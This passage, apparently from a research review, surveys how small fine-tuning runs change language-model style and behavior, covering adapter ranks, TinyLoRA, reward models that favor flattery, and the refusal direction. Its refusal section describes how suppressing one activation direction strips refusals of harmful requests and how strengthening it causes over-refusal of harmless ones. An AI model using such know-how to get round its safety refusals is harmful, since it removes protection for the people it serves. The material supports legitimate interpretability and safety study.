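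Suppression fell from 92% to 83% as the list grew, which could mean that the adapter had too few directions for the longer lists or too few training examples per pattern. The published settings allow at most 12,000 examples, or six per pattern on the shortest list and 1.5 on the longest. The study does not report the trained adapter's singular values, which would help distinguish the two explanations because an adapter of rank 256 can still have a stable rank of 5.

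Evidence from newer models also suggests that stylistic habits can change separately. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing agency Graphite, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. Yet its rate of saying what things are not is 12 times that of human writers. In *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, Franzen (2026) reports a similar split in an Anthropic model. It has almost stopped using em dashes, but 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns still appear in its writing at least twice as often as in human articles on the same topics. If all these habits lay on a single dimension of "AI style", they should have fallen together.

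### Length and other habits of the whole answer

Length looks much simpler to change. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) started from 18,319 pairs of answers that users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena had judged. They had GPT-4o guess why each user preferred the winning answer, which produced 4,469 differently worded preferences. They then merged similar preferences and dropped rare ones, leaving 21 categories such as clarity, conciseness and humor.

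The paper calls this set "low-rank" but does not measure any rank. The categories are labels that GPT-4o grouped by meaning, and two of them could easily rise and fall together.

For each category, they trained two models with DPO and a rank-128 adapter on half the pairs with that label. The "concise" label covers 15% of the data, so half of its pairs is roughly 1,400. After two passes through these pairs, answers to new questions were about 60% shorter.

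More examples did not guarantee a larger effect. Training on only about 130 humor pairs raised the humor score in both models, while training on about 4,400 clarity pairs lowered the clarity score of one model, Ministral 8B. This is possibly because making an answer more concise or humorous is a fairly uniform change, while an answer can be made clearer in many unrelated ways. The clarity category merges 474 different preferences, conciseness 28 and humor 15. But engagement merges 237 and still improved in both models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

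Vodrahalli and colleagues scored each model only on the trait it was trained for, so it is unknown whether the shorter answers were worse in other ways. The one example they published suggests that the answers also lost content. Before training, Qwen2 7B answered a question about making models interpretable with a numbered list of at least six techniques. After training, it wrote one paragraph covering two. When a prompt banned commas, answers similarly became shorter and lost their lists and some of their content.

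### A sentence pattern that preference training made worse

Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, tried to remove one sentence pattern from Qwen2.5 7B, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". The first attempt used DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain versions of the same text. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but its use of the pattern in new Italian texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 times per 10,000 words.

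The second attempt used supervised fine-tuning on the plain versions from 797 pairs, with a rank-32 adapter. The pattern fell from 75.4 uses per 10,000 words to 1.7, well below the human rate of 12 to 14. It makes some sense that this worked better than DPO, because DPO only rewards the gap between two answers, while supervised fine-tuning directly makes the plain wording more likely. But Boggia also enlarged the dataset and doubled the rank between the attempts, so the change in loss function may not explain all of the improvement.

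Boggia then multiplied the adapter's contribution by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The pattern's frequency fell from 61.4 with the adapter off to 23.4 at half strength and 4.7 at full strength. One number can therefore control the habit after training, but this doesn't show that the habit is one-dimensional, because scaling a fixed adapter moves the weights along a straight line whatever the adapter's rank. In promotional texts, the frequency rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength before it fell, although that figure comes from only 12 texts.

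The texts still read well after training, but Boggia did not measure whether their content had changed. A one-line instruction also reduced this habit by 48% to 72% in three Claude models.

### Emojis, flattery and heavy formatting

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, used LoRA to give Llama 3.2 1B a conversational tone suited to speech. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 synthetic examples worked better than a system prompt, and a comparison of meanings showed no loss in content.

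Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on complaints. The model answers a request, and a simulated user replies with a message, such as a request to be brief. The same model then rescores its own answer with the complaint in view. The score of the $i$-th token is

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model first gave the token and $q_i$ the probability it gives after reading the complaint. Training makes tokens with positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with negative $A_i$ less likely. If the user asks for a formal email, "Hey" gets a negative score. The method therefore writes into the weights a change that the model can already make when it sees the request.

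For a simulated user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3 4B to the original in 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so the first 50 amount to about three updates. When the user reversed these preferences after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B on three preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each: no emojis, no filler praise such as "Good question", and less list and markdown formatting. Each preference stayed strong while the model learned the next. The model can therefore learn these preferences without undoing earlier ones, though the changes might still share some directions. The judges assessed only style and were told to ignore factual accuracy, so these personalization tests could not detect a loss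 of content.

### Three meanings of a small run

| Habit | Study | Training examples | LoRA rank | Result | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | Paech and colleagues | Up to 12,000 | 256 | 83–92% fewer | Writing quality within 1% |
| Long answers | Vodrahalli and colleagues | About 1,400 pairs | 128 | About 60% shorter | None measured |
| "Not X, but Y" | Boggia | 797 | 32 | 98% fewer | None measured |
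| Emojis, filler praise, heavy formatting | Kleine Buening and colleagues | 500 each | No adapter reported | Judges preferred the trained model | Earlier preferences kept |

These runs can be small in the number of examples, trained values or dimensions, and a run that is small in one way may not be small in the others. The run on concise answers used about 1,400 pairs, but a rank-128 adapter on the attention matrices of Qwen2 7B has roughly 80 million trained values. If Kleine Buening and colleagues trained without an adapter, as their settings suggest, they adjusted all 4 billion of the model's weights using 50 interactions.

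*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) trains a rank-8 adapter and, separately, a vector for one invented word on the same preference pairs, in which the chosen answer has under 50 words and the rejected one 400 to 450. The user adds the invented word to the prompt to get a short answer. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096-entry activations, the adapter would have about 4 million trained values and the word's vector 4,096.

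Training on few examples also doesn't guarantee a low-rank change. Each token contributes a rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, the outer product of the error at the layer's output and the layer's input. Fifty answers of 200 tokens provide 10,000 terms, enough in principle to fill every dimension of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If the resulting change is still low-rank, it is because the terms point in similar directions, as they might when every example trains the model to give a shorter answer. None of the studies in the table measured this, and their LoRA ranks are only upper limits on the rank of the change.

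### How preference data rewards these habits

Many of these habits probably come from preference training. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models come to favor five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions were rewrites. They then compared which version the reward models preferred with the majority vote of three people.

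The reward models and the people disagreed in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. They disagreed least about lists, in roughly 15% of cases, because people liked the lists too. Large commercial models acting as judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The researchers then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, a feature's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models seem to have turned modest patterns in the data into stronger preferences, though the correlations alone can't prove that the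 data caused them.

A mild human preference for lists can become a near-constant habit even if the reward model learns the 65.5% figure exactly. In the Bradley-Terry model, that figure corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64. The optimal model under the usual training objective multiplies the original odds of a list by $e^{0.64/\beta}$, which is about 600 when $\beta = 0.1$. A model that had used lists in half of its answers would then use them in 99.8%. Actual training usually stops well before this optimum, and rewards depend on much besides lists.

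To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added the unwanted feature to the rejected answer in pairs where neither answer had it. Training on these counterfactual pairs cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left their scores on a general test of reward models almost unchanged. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points, respectively. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points.

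Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already scored lists about as favorably as people did, and flattery somewhat less favorably, so further training against these features overshot. The researchers did not use the corrected reward models to train an assistant, so the effect on an assistant's own habits is untested.

### A verbal tic traced to one reward

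OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic in ChatGPT to its source. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. Answers to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of all uses of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as frequent in those answers as in the rest.

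A reward for sounding nerdy and playful caused the model to overuse "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with either word higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit in later models. The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

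When the probability of a rare word rises by the same factor in two settings, its logit has risen by about the same amount in both. A shift along one direction, regardless of the prompt, would have this effect, so it could explain the equal growth. But OpenAI did not look for such a direction, and the reused training examples might also have spread the habit evenly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used creature words even more than GPT-5.4 despite never having the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction not to mention goblins to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

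## How few trained numbers a fine-tuning run needs

Several research groups have looked for the smallest adapter that still works. In reinforcement learning on math problems, training 13 values gave one model about two thirds of the benefit of full fine-tuning. There is less evidence on changing a model's style, but a few experiments succeeded with a few hundred to a few thousand values.

### Training inside a random subspace

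Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked why a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn a task from a few thousand examples. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they measured how many adjustable numbers the task needs.

Write all the model's weights as one long vector $\theta_0$ with $D$ entries. Choose a much smaller number $d$ and draw a fixed random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Training then adjusts only a vector $z$ with $d$ entries:

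$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Since $z$ starts at zero, training starts from the pretrained model. Changing one entry of $z$ changes every weight, in fixed random proportions. The researchers repeated the training for many values of $d$ and compared each result with full fine-tuning. The smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's score is the intrinsic dimension, written $d_{90}$. For example, if full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%.

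An ordinary random matrix for the text model RoBERTa-Large would have taken 1.42 terabytes of memory at $d = 1{,}000$, so the researchers used a structured random transform that never has to be stored in full. In their better version, some of the trained values set how strongly each layer changes.

With this version, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trained values to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, a task with about 3,700 training examples. It needed 774 for a similar task with 363,000 examples, which is less than four times as many values for about 100 times as much data. BERT-Base, a smaller and earlier model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 values for the same two tasks.

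Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ for six tasks during pretraining. It kept falling, although pretraining never used those tasks. Among existing models, larger ones generally had a lower $d_{90}$, though they also differed in their training methods. The researchers conclude that pretraining compresses later tasks, so a better model needs a shorter description of each task.

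The 90% threshold is lenient. Both tasks have two possible answers, so always giving the more common one scores at least 50%, and a score of 76.5% is only about three quarters of the way from 50% to 85%. On the other hand, a random subspace is a crude choice, and a better one might need fewer values.

A low intrinsic dimension mainly means that good solutions are plentiful. If a model with three weights performs well anywhere on a certain plane, a random line through the starting point will almost always cross that plane, so one trained value is enough, even though the good solutions fill two dimensions. Full fine-tuning may reach a different point on the plane, and a low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply that it moved the weights along only a few directions.

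### Rank 1 in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It varied the adapter rank from 1 to 512 in supervised fine-tuning on two large datasets. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up for a while and then fell behind, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. They kept learning after that, but each further step helped less.

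When Llama 3.1 8B was trained with reinforcement learning on math problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. A larger run with Qwen3 8B gave the same result, and the model's reasoning grew longer with either method. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports that rank 1 and full fine-tuning reached matching training rewards on a 3-billion-weight model.

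The match depends on which layers have adapters. Even when both had about 250 million trained values, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights.

### How much information a reward can supply

Thinking Machines Lab had expected this result from an argument about information. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the update from one answer is a gradient scaled by the advantage $A$. The model wrote the answer itself, so the gradient contains no news about what the developers reward. Only $A$ does. If $A$ can take $B$ different values, then

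$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B,$$

where $G$ is the update, $R$ is the unknown reward rule, $I$ is the information in bits that the update provides about the rule, and $H$ is the entropy of the advantage. With two possible values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, each answer supplies at most one bit.

The math run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. Each answer could supply at most one bit, so the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 3 million values. By an earlier estimate, neural networks can store 2 bits per value, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits, almost 20 times the most the run could supply.

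Supervised fine-tuning supplies far more information. Text typically carries about one bit per token for a language model, so 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens would contain 10 million bits, more than the same adapter can store. Memorizing every word would require storing all of those bits, but learning the general pattern should take much less. Thinking Machines Lab does not say how much less. It also notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more than one bit per answer.

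In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence therefore contained 704 bits of information and had no pattern to learn. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained value, and higher-rank adapters on a tiny test model stored up to 3.4 bits per value.

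They then trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, once with SFT and once with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. At equal accuracy, the SFT adapter had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. When some training answers contained a two-digit secret, the SFT adapter stored 92% of the secret bits and the GRPO adapter stored none. GRPO could reward a secret only if the model guessed it by chance, which almost never happened.

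In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis (2026) found that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3 1.7B whether the model received one reward per answer, per reasoning step or per token. Denser rewards should need higher ranks if information content determines the required rank, and Gernitis concludes that it does not.

The runs were probably too short to support that conclusion. They produced 1,600 answers of up to 1,536 tokens each, or at most about 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.1 million values, which can store 2.2 to 2.8 million bits at the rates that Tan and colleagues measured. Even the densest reward, at one bit per token, would barely have filled the adapter. The accuracy scores also came from only 100 test problems.

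Even if a rank-1 adapter has enough room for the information, it may be unable to express the right change, because it can shift each matrix's output along only one new direction. Only experiments can settle whether rank 1 is enough to express the change.

### TinyLoRA

Morris and colleagues went far below rank 1's 3 million values. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds to each weight matrix $W$ the change

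$$\Delta W = U \Sigma Q V^\top, \qquad Q = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the $r$ largest singular values of $W$ and their singular vectors, so the change can only read from and write to directions that $W$ already uses strongly. The $P_i$ are the fixed random $r \times r$ matrices, and the $v_i$ are the trained coefficients. The main experiments used $r = 2$ because larger values made the results worse.

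Before training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 76% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Training on those problems with GRPO raised its score to 91% with 13 trained values and 95% with 120. SFT reached 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Elsewhere, the same paper lists the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure taken from other work. Training 13 values on harder problems raised the score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points over that baseline, compared with the 15-point gain over the 76% baseline.

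The intrinsic dimension depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Full fine-tuning scored 91.7%, so the 90% threshold from the 2020 experiments would be 82.5%. If the model can score 88.2% before fine-tuning with a suitable prompt, it already passes that threshold. The intrinsic dimension would then be zero, which makes the threshold useless here.

The average over six math benchmarks is more informative, because the untrained models had more room to improve.

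| Values trained | Qwen2.5 3B, average | Share of full gain | Values trained | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7 | – | 0 | 40.3 | – |
| 16 | 37.1 | 29% | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 252 | 45.0 | 80% | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 504 | 46.1 | 88% | 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| All | 48.0 | 100% | All | 55.2 | 100% |

The larger model got more from a handful of values, as in the 2020 experiments.

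Thirteen values at 16-bit precision take up 208 bits. The GSM8K run produced about 90,000 answers (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes), which could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the adapter could store at most 208. The information argument explains why millions of values are enough, but it gives only an upper limit on how much information the adapter has to store, and the task needed far less.

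Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the mathematical knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance toward longer answers. They also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, since Llama models needed about ten times as many trained values to reach the same performance.

SFT may have performed poorly because it weights every token of an example equally, so a tiny adapter may use its capacity on incidental wording. Another possible explanation is that the SFT model learned from answers it had not written, while the GRPO model learned from its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on a model's own answers might behave differently.

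### Other models, other tasks

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor et al., 2026) repeated the TinyLoRA experiments on ten models. With four or fewer trained values, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B improved by at most 1.9 points. On 500 competition problems, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B gained 6.9 points with four trained values, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

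On the same problems, LoRA improved the Instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B by only 2.9 points, whereas Morris and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points from full fine-tuning. The two studies scored answers differently and set different length limits, but the gap suggests that part of the improvement that training 13 values can produce is a better fit to one particular test format, which is close to the style explanation.

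The number of values needed also depends on how well the training method searches. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which tests settings of the trained values and uses a statistical model to choose which to test next. With four trained values, the Qwen base model gained 10.3 points with Bayesian optimization, compared with 6.9 with GRPO.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested TinyLoRA on tasks beyond math. They trained a teacher using standard LoRA and reinforcement learning, then had a TinyLoRA student write its own answers and learn from the teacher's feedback on every token. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance in math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. On math, its reward was also about 10% higher than that of a TinyLoRA model trained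 directly with reinforcement learning. A very small adapter can therefore represent a solution that is hard to find by training only that adapter with reinforcement learning.

### How far this carries over to style

Unlike style, all these tasks have answers that a program can check. Most style training uses SFT or DPO, to which the information argument applies less neatly.

A preference label carries at most one bit, since it only settles which of two answers is better. By that count, the roughly 1,400 pairs that shortened answers by 60% supplied 1,400 bits. But DPO also sees the text of both answers, which the model often did not write. The update from one pair is proportional to

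$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),$$

so the wording of each answer affects the weights. Two answers of 200 tokens contain about 400 bits at one bit per token. Whatever the answers have in common partly cancels in the subtraction, so DPO probably falls somewhere between reinforcement learning and SFT.

The best direct evidence on assistant style comes from an older paper, *Aligner* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which trained the vector of a single artificial token that the model's layers attend to while it answers. The vector and the factors that control its influence total 5,060 values. The paper compared this token with a LoRA adapter of 4.19 million values, using SFT on the same instruction-following examples for both. When GPT-4 judged Llama 2 7B's answers to 80 questions, the single token won 20 comparisons, lost 26 and tied 34.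 Ten tokens, or about 42,000 values, did as well as LoRA. On the 13-billion-weight model, the single token lost more clearly, by 31 to 16.

Zhou and colleagues also trained with DPO on 160,000 safety samples, and GPT-4 rated Aligner's single token about as highly as LoRA. Aligner did not have this size advantage on math, and they infer that language models handle form and knowledge separately. TinyLoRA later complicated this inference by using reinforcement learning to improve math scores with far fewer than 5,060 values. The number of values a task needs therefore depends on the training method as well as on whether the task is about form.

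Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested different LoRA ranks for training refusal instead of a math skill. They used supervised fine-tuning on harmful questions paired with refusals, then measured how much reasoning ability the models lost. On a 14-billion-weight model, rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and competition math among the ranks they tried, and nearly the best for science questions.

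Full fine-tuning on the same kind of data also made the model safe, but its updates to most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, and it damaged reasoning more. A behavior can therefore need a much lower rank than unrestricted training uses. Some of the extra directions may store the wording of particular refusals, much as SFT stored the planted secrets, but the study did not test this.

The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a result in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning from human preferences on a 7-billion-weight Llama model. None of these studies varies the rank of a DPO run that changes tone or formatting. The rank-256 adapter for stock phrases suggests that some habits may benefit from much more capacity.

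The closest test of TinyLoRA on a style comes from robotics. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) trained a robot-control model built on a 7-billion-weight language model. The style was how high the robot carried objects in a simulator. They rewarded greater height on two tasks, provided the robot still completed them, and tested the model on eight others.

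Adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the carrying height by only about 2 millimeters. With 256 trained values, an evolutionary search raised it by 120 millimeters or more on the two trained tasks, with 92% success, but success on the other eight tasks fell from 96% to 24%. GRPO with 256 values raised the height by about 65 millimeters, and success on the other eight tasks fell to 54%. Scaling the GRPO update down to 60% of its size kept about half of the extra height and brought success on those eight tasks back to 93%.

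Training more values generally allowed a larger change in height for the same loss of success on other tasks. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled each GRPO update so that success on the other tasks was 90%, training 8 values raised the height by about 3 millimeters, 32 by about 15 and 256 by about 36, with no further gain at 384. Training hundreds of values helped even though the reward measured only one quantity, probably because the update had to raise the arm higher without disrupting the model's other behavior.

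### Why 13 trained values do not mean 13 dimensions

Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, for a total of 196. The figure of 13 trained values fits a setup in which each group of up to 16 matrices shares one value. The change to each matrix is then one trained number times a fixed matrix, $U \Sigma P V^\top$, which has rank 2 because $r = 2$. The 13 values therefore produce 196 changes of rank 2. With $r = 64$, the same 13 values would produce changes of rank 64. In the random-subspace method, even one trained value usually gives a matrix a full-rank change, because it multiplies a full matrix of random numbers.

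The 13 trained values may correspond to fewer than 13 behavioral dimensions, since all of them might affect only response length. Adjusting them can change at most 13 scores independently, but that limit applies only to the models this adapter can produce. Kulkarni and colleagues drew new random matrices for each repetition, so the set of possible models differed each time.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, similarly found many solutions in activations. They froze a model and trained one fixed vector for each chosen layer, added to every token's activation, to imitate a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, these vectors recovered more than 85% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. They then trained more sets of vectors, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. On a science benchmark with a 1.5-billion-weight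 model, the first set alone reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth alone reached 62.0%.

Many different directions lead to similar behavior, like the many lines that cross the plane in the three-weight example. If one vector per layer were enough because reinforcement learning had changed only one direction, the eighth set should have had almost no effect, which is not what happened.

Fixed vectors recovered much less when the model they were meant to match had not been through reinforcement learning, and they also worked poorly near the output. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved results there, even though each layer still used a single direction.

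"One vector" also tends to mean one per layer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) matched full reinforcement learning on math benchmarks by training a vector at each layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) then trained a vector at one layer at a time. Most of these single-layer vectors improved the model, but none did as well as the full set when the model sampled its answers at random.

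## Refusal as a direction, and how training makes it one

Refusal is the best-known case in which one direction seems to control a trained behavior. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each that largely separates refusing from complying. Strengthening this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it makes the model refuse harmful ones much less often. With the direction strengthened, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

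The causal effect means that one direction is enough to control refusal, but other directions might control it too, and refusal might have several components, including some that this direction misses. Still, the result held in five model families, some trained with preference methods and some without, so it probably has a general cause.

### When the direction appears

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for the direction in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model rarely refused, and the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests had almost no effect on its behavior. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests and had a working refusal direction. The direction had a larger effect in the copies released after DPO and reinforcement learning,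 but it barely changed.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also concludes that post-training builds most of the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the direction in a base model and the one in the finished assistant was 0.156, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Only about 2% of the final direction's squared length therefore lies along the base model's direction (0.156² ≈ 0.024). Noise in the estimates can't explain the low similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. Across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the base model was not drifting toward the final direction.

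### The push from a refusal's first word

Labunets proposes that refusal is concentrated because refusals in training data tend to open with the same words. Take the activation $h$ in the last layer, just before the model writes its answer. The output layer holds a vector $w_t$ for every token $t$, and the token's logit is $w_t \cdot h$, plus a constant. If a training example is a refusal that begins with token $r$, the loss on that token is $-\log p_r$, and the change in $h$ that reduces it fastest is

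$$-\nabla_h \ell = w_r - \sum_t p_t\, w_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model currently gives to token $t$. The push points toward the output vector of the refusal's first word and away from the average output vector of the words the model expected.

Suppose the only possible first words are "Sure", "I" and "Sorry", with output vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on one harmful request, and 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 on another. If both refusals open with "I", the pushes are (−0.90, 0.95, −0.05) and (−0.80, 0.90, −0.10), which are nearly parallel, with a cosine above 0.99. If the second refusal opens with "Sorry" instead, its push is (−0.80, −0.10, 0.90), and the cosine falls to 0.37, staying above zero because both examples still push away from "Sure".

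### The stable-rank lemma

Labunets makes the role of repetition exact with a lemma about stable rank, the soft count of the directions that matter in a matrix. Write the first words of $N$ refusals as a matrix $E$ with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the word that opens that refusal and zeros everywhere else. The columns are at right angles to one another, because no refusal has two first words. The squared singular values are therefore just the counts $c_k$ of the different openings. They add up to $N$, and the largest is the count of the commonest opening, so

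$$\text{stable rank of } E = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\text{share of the commonest opening}}.$$

| How 100 refusals open | Squared singular values | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 100 | 100/100 = 1 |
| Three openings, used 50, 25 and 25 times | 50, 25, 25 | 100/50 = 2 |
| Four openings, used 25 times each | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100/25 = 4 |
| 50 alike and 50 all different | 50, then fifty values of 1 | 100/50 = 2 |

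The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening. In the last row, the ordinary rank is 51, but the stable rank is the same as with three openings. If 90 out of 100 refusals began with "I'm sorry", the stable rank would be about 1.1, however the other ten began.

The lemma describes the targets, and several steps separate them from the activations where the refusal direction lies. The push also depends on the model's predictions, which can be similar across prompts and so produce a shared push, such as the one away from "Sure". The push then passes back through the layers. If every example went through the same linear map, identical pushes would stay parallel, and the stable rank of any set of pushes could change by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio between the most and the least that the map stretches any direction. In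 a real network the map differs between prompts, so this bound is only a guide. In OLMo, the stable rank of the gradients roughly doubled from the last layer back to the middle of the network.

### How well the predicted geometry matched

To test the account, Labunets made one tiny weight update to the finished assistant model, using the first word of a single answer, then recorded how the activation moved and undid the update. Labunets repeated these steps for each of the other examples. The test used seven sets of harmful requests and three kinds of answers: the model's own refusals, answers that did not refuse, and random English words.

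Updates on refusals moved the average activation toward the refusal direction, while updates on non-refusing answers and on random words moved it the opposite way. This effect was clear in the middle of the network and weaker at the last layer. In the middle layer, the main axis of the updates matched the refusal direction only moderately, with an average cosine of 0.56. That is far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space, but it means the axis accounts for less than a third of the refusal direction's squared length.

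The predicted updates and the observed differences between harmful and harmless requests had closely matching stable ranks, about 1 to 3 out of a possible 60. This is a fairly weak test, because any set of vectors that share a large average has a stable rank near 1. It also provides little information about the weights, whose changes had a much higher stable rank when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained refusal with full fine-tuning.

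The match was poorest for the directions that remain after subtracting the average. At the last layer, updates on refusals shared more of these directions with the observed differences than updates on the other answers did. At the middle layer, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of requests than on the kind of answer. An overlap that changes little when random words replace the refusals probably reflects the topics of the requests. The first-word account therefore explains the main refusal direction better than the smaller ones around it.

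### Training with more varied openings

If refusal is concentrated because refusals tend to start with the same words, varying those words should spread it out. Labunets first paired the same 80 harmful requests with refusals from a pool of 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first word, and computed the gradients without training the model. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of phrases. At the last layer, it soon leveled off because the model's predictions were the same in every condition.

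Next, Labunets chose groups of 80 requests so that the dataset's refusals had more varied openings in some groups than in others. The groups with more varied openings had activation differences of higher stable rank, and their refusals depended somewhat less on the single direction. But the groups contained different requests, so a wider range of topics could also explain these results.

The most informative experiment kept the requests fixed. Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in equal shares, and compared the models once each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was again higher and suppressing one direction removed fewer refusals. Across training, suppression lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

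This is good evidence that the wording of refusals affects how concentrated they become, but it comes from one small model, English text and 40 questions. Labunets tested robustness only against interventions on a single direction and doubts that varied wording would be a complete defense. The derivation covers only the first word of the refusal, while ordinary SFT trains on every word. It also does not cover DPO, though a similar gradient argument exists for it.

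### When reasoning comes before the refusal

The first-word account suggests that refusals should look different inside a model that reasons before deciding whether to refuse. If every response starts with reasoning, the first word no longer distinguishes refusals from helpful answers.

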